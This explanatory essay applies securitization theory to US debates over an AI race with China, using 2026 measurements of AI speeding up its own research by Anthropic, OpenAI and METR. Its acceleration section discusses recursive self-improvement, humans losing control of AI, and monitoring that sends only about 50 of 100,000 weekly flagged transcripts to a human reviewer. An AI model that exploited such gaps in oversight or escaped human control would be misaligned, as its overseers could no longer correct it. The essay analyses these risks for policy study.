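# Securitization of AI progress: how a race with China turns signs of self-accelerating AI into arguments for speed

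## Signs that AI is speeding up its own development, and the opposite policies drawn from them

Securitization is the process by which an audience, such as a legislature or the voters, comes to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies actions normal political rules and trade-offs would not allow. In the United States, AI progress could be securitized in this way, with China as the rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) traces how the idea of a race took hold. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, and President Trump has since said that whoever wins AI wins.

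During 2026, measurements began to suggest that AI systems were speeding up the research that produces better AI systems. Some people took this acceleration evidence as a reason to slow down or add safeguards, because humans might lose control of the process (the safety reading). Others took it as a reason to go faster, so that China does not get there first (the race reading).

### Recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion

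Researchers at an AI company improve its models by deciding what to try, writing code, running experiments on large banks of chips, interpreting the results and building whatever worked into the next model. For most of the field's history, people did all of this. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems do the research, so that a better model does better research, which produces the next model sooner. In *When AI builds itself*, an essay from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve the term for the point where a system designs and develops its own successor with no human help. They write that Anthropic has not reached that point and that nothing makes it inevitable.

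Some theorists expect an intelligence explosion if the cycle of AI improving AI closes, and a made-up example shows why. Suppose one generation of models takes twelve months to build, and each generation is good enough at research to cut the time to the next by a third. The generations then take 12 months, 8 months, a little over 5, and so on, and the endless series adds up to only 36 months. Progress would keep accelerating until something outside the cycle, such as the supply of chips or electricity, held it back. If instead each improvement is harder to find than the last, and the better researchers only just keep up, a new generation still arrives every twelve months. Even a large one-time speed-up of research therefore need not lead to an explosion. Rendall and colleagues, who take the possibility of an explosion seriously, point readers to the philosopher David Thorstad for one of the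 strongest cases against it.

### What the laboratories measured about themselves

Anthropic's early figures concerned code. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and in the second quarter the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it counts lines and ignores their quality. Coding is also only one part of research, and the parts that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole, a principle known as Amdahl's law. If coding took half of a researcher's time and became eight times faster while everything else stayed the same, the whole job would go about 1.8 times faster. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reached a somewhat higher estimate. He assumed that the new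 code is as good as the old, applied standard economic models, and concluded that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He presented this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree.

In September Anthropic published a broader measure, its R&D Automation Index. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026), published by Engadget, reports that the share of work Claude leads rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model then graded the degree of automation on a scale from the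 research institute Epoch AI, which runs from level 0 (no AI) to level 5 (no human). "Leads" refers to level 4, meaning the AI does most of the task from a high-level instruction and a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, and none of it reached level 5. The index has an obvious weakness in that a Claude model graded Claude's role. It also tracks who does the work, not how much faster the work gets done.

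On September 6, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. According to the post's appendix, such numbers establish little by themselves. Experiments per researcher rose along with agent use, but there was also a large increase in compute, the computing power available to train and run AI systems. In more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, a human had to step in at least once.

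AI is still weakest at choosing what to work on. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents produced. Anthropic tested this skill on 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A Claude judge that knew how things had turned out preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 percent for the best model of the previous November. This does not show that models choose better than researchers overall, because on 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 percent of the time.

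### What METR measured from outside

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of a set of tasks, fits a curve to a model's chance of success as the tasks get longer, and finds the length at which that chance is 50 percent. According to Anthropic, this horizon rose from about four minutes for a model released in March 2024 to twelve hours for one released two years later, and it now doubles roughly every four months, down from seven. However, METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable, and one Claude model has already reached that limit. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55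 percent, so the trend steepened although no model had changed. A time horizon measures what a model can do, which is little evidence of whether models are helping to build their successors.

The best outside evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held some fifteen interviews and took no payment. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and said that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise its staff. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch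 Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. That score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. Taken literally, 80 percent of the extra 0.9 means that AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, a little short of a doubling.

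That figure is uncertain. When METR counted models from all developers, the acceleration shrank to 1.4 times. The difference could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later climb look steeper than it was, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR did not settle which. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two more of METR's cautions, that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. In an informal poll, staff said the newest internal model made them up to twelve times as fast, which METR treated as very weak evidence. An earlier study, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem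 at length before they answer. A new training method can produce a burst of progress even if AI is not doing the research. METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration of late 2025, and it puts AI's share higher for the period since.

Outsiders have few ways to check any of this. Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, observes that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from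 companies, and that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or to rule out in advance.

Within three months, Anthropic changed its judgment on whether it had reached the threshold in its safety policy, the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version of the same document expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it still considered a figure above two plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In September, the system card (the safety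 document that accompanies a release) for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On November 9 Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but a day later it told prospective investors that the company had met it.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true because the second rests on what Anthropic expects from future models. At the end of the month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to soon (quoted in Tech Trenches, *Same Song, New Ticker*). By its own account, then, Anthropic had passed a warning line because of a forecast, but full recursive self-improvement had not begun.

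### One doubling, two policies

If METR's central estimate is right, a month of work now brings the progress that two months used to bring. This strengthens the safety case for a laboratory to halt for three months and test its models. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each model arrives sooner than the last, which leaves less time to verify it before it helps build the next. The same estimate also strengthens the race case against the halt, because the laboratory would give up six months of progress at the old rate, twice as much as before, while a competitor with similar tools would gain it. In another episode, Rodriguez (2026) describes the extreme case, in which one company pauses for a month while a rival's AI does all of the rival's research. The rival pulls ahead by several months, and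 its lead widens for as long as the pause lasts.

Rodriguez, who does not advocate racing, concludes that companies cannot be trusted to slow down on their own and that someone must set rules for all of them at once. But if the rival is China rather than another company, her arithmetic supports the race reading, because no American regulator can bind a Chinese laboratory. The race reading is also compatible with concern for safety. Anthropic says it would like the world to have the option of a pause, but it also warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely lets the least cautious developers catch up.

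A more precise measurement would not end this disagreement, because it would raise or lower the stakes for both camps together. A speedup of 3 rather than 1.3 would make the danger greater and testing more urgent, but a pause would also sacrifice more progress.

The camps also disagree about control. Someone who expects safety research to speed up as much as everything else has little reason to fear a doubling of speed. OpenAI hopes for this, since an automated AI researcher could also do safety research, but says it cannot assume that safety will keep pace. A little evidence supports the hope. Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and they closed 97 percent of the gap between the worst and best achievable results. Two human researchers had closed about 23 percent in a week. But humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring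 rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data, mostly capability benchmarks, may not reveal whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, or whether human oversight can keep up. Oversight is already a problem of scale at Anthropic. According to its September figures, its monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and roughly 50 of them go to a human reviewer.

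Beliefs about China matter just as much, but METR's figure describes one company in San Francisco. It doesn't show whether Chinese laboratories are accelerating too, or how quickly they could exploit an American pause.

Writers also disagree about what a lead is worth. Some think that the first state to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could dominate every other, so even a few months may be decisive. Rendall and colleagues reply that a lead is worth nothing to a country that loses control of the system it has raced to build. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, accepts that self-acceleration is coming but concludes that the United States still has room for pacing, meaning deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. He estimates that the United States leads by only a few months in research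 but has about nine times as much compute. He argues that as AI takes over more of the research, more compute will mean faster research, so a country with far more chips could give up some of its lead to work on safety and security and still match its rival's pace afterwards. This argument has force if the contest lasts for years, but it will not reassure anyone who expects the first laboratory to automate AI research to be beyond reach within months, however many chips the others own.

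## How an issue becomes a security emergency: the theory of securitization

METR's estimate of a doubled pace leads to the conclusion that America must not slow down, or that governments must step in before humans lose control, only if someone argues that the doubling endangers something vital and others agree. Securitization theory explains how such arguments succeed or fail. Researchers known as the Copenhagen School developed the theory from the late 1980s, and Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave it its standard form in *Security* (1998).

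Most earlier security scholars took threats as given and asked how states should use force against them. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde asked how an issue comes to count as a security matter. They thought this could happen to economic, environmental and national identity issues as well as military ones.

### The parts of the theory

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) applies the theory's five components to American debates. One is the securitizing actor, the person or body that presents an issue as a threat, such as a president, a general or the head of an AI company. Another is the referent object, which is whatever the actor claims is in danger, usually a state but sometimes something larger. When an actor speaks for humanity as a whole, scholars call the process macrosecuritization.

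The existential threat is a danger to the referent object's survival. For a state, Wæver takes this to mean losing the power to govern itself, which can happen without mass death (*Securitization and Desecuritization*, 1995). Such a danger takes priority over every other issue because a state that has lost its sovereignty can no longer decide how to handle the others.

The actor presents the threat as a reason for exceptional measures, such as the COVID lockdowns, detention without trial in response to Islamist terrorism, and the war in Vietnam. These examples come from Gideon Futerman's *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024), a reply to a well-known essay that urged the United States to win the race to superintelligence. The last component is the audience, whose agreement the actor needs before taking exceptional measures.

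Wæver describes the word "security" as a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, as a promise does. A minister who calls a development a matter of national security claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to stop it. The claim can fail, and a government that demands emergency powers and doesn't get them loses authority.

Such a claim is only a securitizing move. Securitization also requires the audience to accept the claim. Suppose the head of an AI company tells a Senate committee that the nation will not survive if China automates AI research first, and asks for an exemption from environmental law. If the senators thank him and change nothing, he has made a securitizing move, but the issue has not been securitized. This difference is easy to overlook because speeches are public and simple to collect, while acceptance is harder to observe. A researcher who counts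 alarming statements about AI learns how often people try to securitize it, but not how often they succeed.

The Copenhagen School names three conditions that make securitization more likely to succeed. First, the claim should follow a plot that includes a threat to survival, a point of no return and a way out. Second, the speaker should have authority with the audience. Third, it helps if the danger resembles things that people already fear, as tanks on a border do. Self-accelerating AI fits the plot well, since an intelligence explosion would be a point of no return. It is less familiar as a danger, because nobody has lived through an intelligence explosion. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) suggests that this unfamiliarity may make the claim easier to accept. People who use commercial AI every day can compare talk of its threats with their own experience, but they have no experience that would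 help them resist an abstract claim about superintelligence.

### Why five deaths can matter more than ten

Futerman uses an example to show that what counts as a security issue does not depend on the number of victims. Country A builds a coal power plant near its border with country B, and the pollution kills ten of B's citizens every year. Almost everyone would think it insane for B to bomb the plant. If A instead fires a missile into B and kills five people, bombing the launch site becomes a serious option, although the missile killed half as many people as the plant kills in a year.

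Wæver's work suggests this is because security has historically concerned contests of will, in which one state tries to force something on another. The missile is a deliberate challenge to B's control of its own territory, while the pollution is a by-product of making electricity and isn't meant to make B do anything.

B's government may simply be making a sensible forecast. One missile suggests that more may follow, and the next might hit a city, whereas the plant will probably go on killing about ten people a year. So the example shows that we can't predict what people will treat as a security issue from the number of deaths, but it doesn't show that their choice is arbitrary.

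People can also reclassify the same ten deaths a year from the plant's pollution. Suppose B's president announces that A put the plant on the border to poison B's citizens, and asks parliament for permission to destroy it. Parliament securitizes the pollution if it approves the strike, but the president's move fails if parliament sends the matter to a joint commission on air quality.

### What later scholars changed

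Thierry Balzacq, Sarah Léonard and Jan Ruzicka review the theory's development in *'Securitization' revisited* (2016). In his own work, Balzacq moved attention from the speaker to the audience. He argues that actors persuade with metaphors, images, analogies and emotions as well as arguments, and that their success depends on what the audience already knows and on the circumstances. The 1998 book sometimes treats the word "security" as powerful enough to change a situation by itself, but Balzacq thinks the situation also affects who can speak about security with any authority. On his view, reading a speech is not enough to tell whether it will succeed. A warning that China will automate AI research may mean a great deal to people who have worried about Chinese espionage for years, but little to people who think of AI as a chatbot.

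A group of scholars often called the Paris School, including Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans, doubt that securitization needs a dramatic speech. They study police officers, border guards and intelligence officers, who can turn a subject such as asylum into a security matter through databases and daily routine. When the same professionals handle migration, terrorism and drug trafficking, they come to see all three as related security problems and stop considering them in other ways, such as in terms of inequality.

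Basaran, whose work Balzacq and his co-authors discuss, found that governments often use ordinary laws to create seemingly exceptional arrangements, such as waiting zones inside airports. If she is right, an analyst who looks only for emergency measures will miss much securitization. For example, *High vs. Low AGI* counts visa limits on Chinese AI researchers as successful securitization, but an official who applies such a limit makes no speech and asks no legislature for special powers.

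Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009), in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*, considered what happens when only specialists understand the danger. They treated computer security as a field with its own threats and referent objects, where networks and individual users matter politically because of their connection to the state, society and the economy. They defined technification as making a political claim about danger look like a technical question that only experts can settle. Experts gain authority over what counts as a threat, and everyone else finds it harder to object.

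Evidence that AI progress is accelerating is very open to technification because outsiders can check so little of it. A senator who is told that progress has doubled in speed has almost nothing to argue with, whether she suspects the true figure is lower or higher.

### Threat, risk and normal politics

Governments often treat something as dangerous without naming an enemy or declaring an emergency. Corry introduced the term "riskification" for this practice in *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012), while writing about climate change. It means treating an issue as a long-term risk and managing it with precautions. As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells summarize his argument, riskification lets officials act without a threat to survival, makes security one concern alongside social and economic ones, and replaces emergency measures with long-term planning.

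Mark Rhinard and colleagues used a similar distinction in 2024 to compare how countries adapt to climate change. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapted this scheme for AI, and the table gives their version in slightly simpler words.

| | Threat | Risk | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people describe the issue | Direct harm to the survival of something they value | Conditions that could lead to harm to something they can govern | Something they can measure, adjust and govern |
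| What they want to do | Defend it against an outside threat | Govern it better and make it more resilient | Get the most benefit while weighing it against other goods |
| What this justifies | Exceptional measures, such as secrecy and unconstrained action | Precautions, including safety margins | Trade-offs with other goods |

A doubling in the pace of AI research could fit any of the three columns. An official who treats it as a threat might say that China is about to pull ahead and that the government should build data centers in secret. Another might present the AI itself as the threat and ask for the power to shut laboratories down. A regulator who treats the doubling as a risk might require outside testing before a new model may do research on its successor. In normal politics, lawmakers would weigh faster research against electricity prices and jobs, as they do with other industries.

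Many AI rules need no securitization. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results. Drug makers and the aviation industry already face similar requirements. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think a system in which the government registers, monitors and controls every AI model above a certain capability would probably require securitization first.

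They also see drawbacks in both kinds of security argument. Talk of threats produces a constant sense of crisis, takes resources from other priorities and lets states avoid normal procedures. Talk of risk can make people feel permanently insecure and lead them to police their own behavior. They favor treating AI as a risk for now and moving it into normal politics over time. They assume there is time for this. Someone who expects AI to automate its own research within a year will think long-term planning is too slow, whichever danger they have in mind.

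### Problems with "audience" and "success"

According to the 1998 book, "the issue is securitized only if and when the audience accepts it as such". Buzan and his co-authors said little about who belongs to the audience or what counts as acceptance. Wæver had earlier written that a security problem is whatever elites declare to be one, which gives the audience no role. Stritzel (2007) argues that the theory has two centers that do not fit together, one in which words themselves create a security issue and another in which it emerges from a social process between speakers and listeners. Buzan and Wæver later suggested that the relevant audience may be impossible to identify, which makes the theory harder to test. *The Audience in Securitization Theory* focuses on this problem and aims to help scholars identify whom an actor has to persuade.

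One reply is to look for what Balzacq and colleagues call the enabling audience, the people who can authorize the measure. Their example is Paul Roe's study of Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Tony Blair did not win the public's moral support, but he won Parliament's formal support, and Britain went to war. For AI in the United States, the enabling audience is Congress if the measure needs a law or new money, and the president if an executive order is enough. Voters influence both, but public fear of China does not by itself authorize a measure.

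"Success" is just as vague. In the 1998 book, a claim need only gain enough resonance to make emergency measures possible, but the book gives no way to measure resonance. Jackson proposed using a change in policy as the sign of success. This is easier to observe, but policies change by degrees and for other reasons too. A subsidy for American chip factories might pass because of China, or because it brings jobs to several states. Research has also concentrated on cases where securitization succeeded, so scholars know less about failed moves. These problems make it hard to give a yes-or-no verdict, but an analyst can still ask separately who made the claim, who accepted it and what they did about it.

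Even a clearly successful securitization does little to predict how governments will then handle the issue. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the United States, the European Union and China, uses securitization to explain how AI reached the security agenda. It uses the habits and rules of their separate bureaucracies to explain why the three then governed AI so differently.

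### Securitized threats can be real

Securitization theory is about how people talk about threats and provides no test of whether those threats are real, so it cannot help a government find out whether an invasion is coming. Copenhagen School scholars would reply that they are instead asking how a community comes to agree that something threatens its survival.

Whether a threat is real and whether people accept it as one are separate questions. Most Americans came to accept that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction that he could easily use, but he did not have them. American leaders went to war in Vietnam to stop communism, but Futerman points out that Vietnam became communist and the United States still won the Cold War within three decades. Conversely, many diseases kill people without anyone declaring an emergency. A threat can also be both real and accepted, but even when an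 army crosses the border, a government still has to declare it a danger and persuade people to fight.

Showing that someone has securitized the race with China is therefore no reason to think the race is imaginary. Those who fear that China could gain a decisive lead may be right, depending on China's chips, models and intentions. People who fear losing control of AI may also be right. Securitization theory can help people notice when an audience has accepted a claim without much evidence, and explain why the claim becomes harder to revisit afterwards. Futerman worries that securitizing AI as a national matter would leave little room for open questioning, and secrecy would make this worse, because people cannot correct an estimate they are not allowed to see.

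### Returning issues to normal politics

Wæver usually prefers to treat fewer issues as security matters. His slogan is "less security, more politics", and he calls moving an issue out of security and back into ordinary politics desecuritization. His main example is Eastern Europe during the Cold War, where communist governments treated political change as a threat to the system's survival. Western governments that wanted change had to avoid giving them an excuse for repression. Under Willy Brandt, West Germany tried to reassure the eastern governments that their position was stable, so that they would have less reason to treat contact with the West as an attack.

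Wæver interprets the 1989 collapse of the communist system in Eastern Europe as a failed speech act. In his view, the elites had lost confidence in their own account of the world, and nobody was willing to call for order. He also thinks leaders will always be tempted to use security claims for their own purposes, because these claims free them from rules that bind everyone else.

Securitization also does harm internationally, which Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) illustrates with the security dilemma. One state arms to protect itself, others cannot tell whether it plans to attack, so they arm too, and everyone ends up less safe.

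Rita Floyd, a scholar of security ethics, thinks securitization is sometimes the right choice. In *The Morality of Security* (2019), she borrows from just war theory, the tradition that asks when it is right to go to war. For securitization to be justified, she argues, the danger must be real, not just believed or claimed by leaders. The thing under threat must deserve protection because it serves basic human needs, and the actor must sincerely intend to protect it. The expected good must outweigh the harm, and securitizing must be more likely to succeed than milder alternatives. She also limits what governments may do during an emergency and expects them to end it when the danger has passed. Hobson (2023), in *Existential security*, finds a similarly favorable view of security in the work of Nathan Sears, who wrote about threats to all of humanity.

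Floyd's criteria bring back the question that the Copenhagen School set aside. Under them, people who want to race would need evidence that China is close to a decisive lead and that American speed would prevent it. People who want an emergency halt would need evidence that a loss of control is likely and that a halt would make it less likely. The criteria are hard to apply because, during an emergency, the officials who judge whether a threat is real often gain power if they decide that it is.

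Whether Wæver or Floyd is right depends in good part on how much time is available. If AI progress takes years to become dangerous, legislatures can hold hearings, correct mistakes and regulate as usual, and Wæver's caution looks wise. If the danger could arrive within months, ordinary politics might not produce a response in time, and Floyd's case becomes much stronger.

### How to tell whether someone has securitized AI acceleration

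Five questions help to establish whether a government has securitized AI acceleration, whatever one thinks of the result.

1. Has someone with authority claimed that acceleration endangers the survival of something in particular, such as the United States or humanity, and asked for a specific measure?
2. Has the body that can authorize the measure accepted this claim? Votes, orders and official justifications are better evidence than applause.
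3. Does the measure set aside a rule or trade-off that would otherwise apply?
4. Would the measure probably have gone through anyway, for example because it creates jobs?
5. Does the public agree, or only officials?

Securitization succeeds when the authorizing body accepts the claim about survival and adopts an exceptional measure because of it. Under the race reading, for example, Congress could exempt AI data centers from environmental law on the stated ground that China would otherwise automate research first. Under the safety reading, Congress could let officials halt a training run at once, without the usual hearings, because humans might lose control of the model.

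Securitization can partly succeed in several ways. Officials might repeat the language of survival and then bargain over an ordinary budget. A president might act alone after Congress has refused, or lawmakers might approve a measure while the public rejects its justification, as happened in Britain over Iraq. Visa checks and export rules might also accumulate without anyone openly arguing for an emergency. The Paris School would call this last case securitization, but a strict reader of the 1998 book would hesitate to.

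Securitization fails when someone claims that national survival is at stake and the authorizing body rejects the claim, ignores it or treats survival as one consideration among many. Lawmakers might reject an emergency halt but still require laboratories to report their test results, because they already require this of drug makers. That law could be a good one even though the securitizing move failed.

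## How AI progress came to be described as a contest with China

When evidence that AI was speeding up its own development began to appear in 2026, American officials and executives had been describing AI as a contest with China for almost nine years, but they did not all mean the same contest. Some wanted American armed forces to have better AI than China's. Others wanted the United States to build superintelligence first, believing that no rival could catch up afterwards. Still others wanted market share, with most of the world running on American chips and software. Someone who says only that America must win could mean any of these goals, which lead to different policies, most obviously on whether to sell chips to China.

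### China's 2017 plan and the first American reactions

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, told every ministry and provincial government to carry out a national AI plan, *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). The plan opens with the aims of seizing a strategic opportunity and building "China's first-mover advantage". DigiChina published an English *Full Translation* (2017) within two weeks, and English readers paid most attention to the goal of making China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) notes that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any target, so the state was joining an effort that industry had started.

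Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which openly criticizes the race story, traces American fears of losing to China back to this plan. Booz Allen, a defense contractor, and the think tank CSIS compared the moment to the space race in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that Chinese technology companies were a strategic threat and that restrictions on innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make American firms fall behind. The following year Defense Secretary Mark Esper also cited China's ambitions, in his case to ask technology companies to help the military with weapons and logistics.

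Americans had some reason to take the plan as a challenge, because the Chinese government wrote in it about first-mover advantage, which means getting ahead of others. But leading an industry is an economic goal, and China's wish to do so did not obviously endanger anyone's survival. American speakers added the claim that it did over the next few years.

### The National Security Commission on AI

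Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in its defense authorization act for 2019. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019) stated that the United States was in a strategic competition centered on AI, with its security and economy at stake. The report mentioned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform all the intellectual tasks people can, but focused on "narrow" systems that were already in use or close to it. It added that "AI is not hidden in a top secret Manhattan Project", since the algorithms were public and many countries had published their plans.

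By March 2020, NSCAI's commissioners were describing their purpose, in *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), as speeding up American efforts "to win the AI competition". In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, which opens the commission's 2021 final report, Schmidt and Work warned that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They called China a peer in many areas of AI and a leader in some applications, and they wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. They also called the competition a contest of values, citing China's use of AI for surveillance and repression.

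Schmidt and Work's letter follows the plot that the Copenhagen School expects of a persuasive security claim. It describes a danger, a way out, and a limited time to act, which it supports with Henry Kissinger's remark that leaders have the most freedom to act when they know the least. Although Schmidt and Work used the language of emergency, they mostly wanted appropriations, and their model was the Interstate Highway System, which a Republican president and a Democratic Congress funded in 1956. They asked for $40 billion for AI research, perhaps $35 billion for chip factories, and a new White House council, all of which are the ordinary business of a legislature.

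Critics thought the language did harm anyway. An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, accepts that concern about Chinese surveillance is urgent but argues that the commission treated a conflict between two civilizations as inevitable and just. Schmidt and Work left some room for cooperation, since they favored racing "together with partners" on projects such as vaccines.

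### Chip controls and the turn to AGI

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. NSCAI had asked for tighter controls on that equipment. Transformer, relying on reporting by *Wired*, traces much of the work to a few officials who had overlapped at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had been an NSCAI commissioner. Some of the people making the case therefore also had the power to act on it, and the administration used export rules, which did not need a vote in Congress. The securitizing move did not have to win over a separate audience, which matters for judging whether it succeeded.

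The officials' motives for the 2022 chip controls are harder to establish. Transformer reports that they acted partly from the belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. But it also reports that senior officials became much more worried about AGI after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which happened after the controls were imposed. A wish to keep advanced chips away from China's armed forces would explain the decision equally well.

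After ChatGPT's release, three ideas spread through Washington: AGI was near, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate every rival. Chips became the obvious place to apply pressure, because a country short of them struggles to train the largest models. In January 2025, Axios reporters looking back on the Biden years wrote that every background conversation with the president's senior staff had come back to the subject of China.

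Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the view of AI progress as a contest with China its best-known form in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Earlier speakers had usually left some part of the claim vague. Aschenbrenner named the Chinese Communist Party as the enemy, argued that the free world's "very survival" was at stake, and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing power and energy. The same year, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a gentler version, in which a coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly, restrict its rivals' access to chips, and offer to share the benefits with countries that sided with it.

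### A "Manhattan Project-like" program

On November 19, 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to advise it on the security side of trade with China, delivered its *2024 Report to Congress*, approved by all 12 members. The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The recommendation called for Congress to let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. The defense secretary would give AI supplies a "DX rating", the top priority in defense purchasing, which requires suppliers to fill the government's orders before anyone else's. That rating would set aside normal market rules on the ground of a race, which nothing in Schmidt and Work's letter would have done.

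The commission was less careful in defining the goal of the race. It defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, then added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Surpassing the best people is close to superintelligence and could come years after matching people in general. A program to build systems that match people might end before the contest it was meant to decide had begun.

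Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had put the idea to his colleagues, told Axios (2025) in February that they should assume China could surprise them at any time, and that they shouldn't wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was further ahead than expected. This is an argument for acting without evidence of a Chinese lead. It has some force, since intelligence agencies do miss things, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had impressed many Americans with its R1 model only weeks before. But if a lack of evidence is no reason to wait, it is hard to say what could show that the program was unnecessary.

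Axios also asked about the danger of humans losing control of AGI. Kuiken conceded that there were risks along the way, but mainly answered that he would rather the American government had this capability than the Chinese government. That is a good answer to the question of who should own a controllable system, but people who hold the safety reading worry that nobody would control it. The other commissioner, Randall Schriver, said he would be more concerned about complacency while China surged ahead than about light regulation.

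Congress, which could authorize the program, did not take it up. In February the commissioners were still circulating their report among lawmakers, and Congress was busy with a budget bill. The proposal framed the stakes as existential more openly than any other of the period, but it had less effect on the audience it needed than the chip controls, which had been presented with far less drama.

### DeepSeek and the Action Plan

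President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, the same day that DeepSeek released R1. Three American speakers thought the Chinese model showed that the race was close, but they drew different conclusions from it. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, used it to argue for deregulation, saying that R1 proved Trump right because Biden's order had hampered American companies regardless of whether China would do the same. Schriver found the timing helpful for tightening export controls. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defense software company Palantir, concluded that "we are at war with China" (Povolny, 2025, *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*), which amounted to an argument for something like mobilization.

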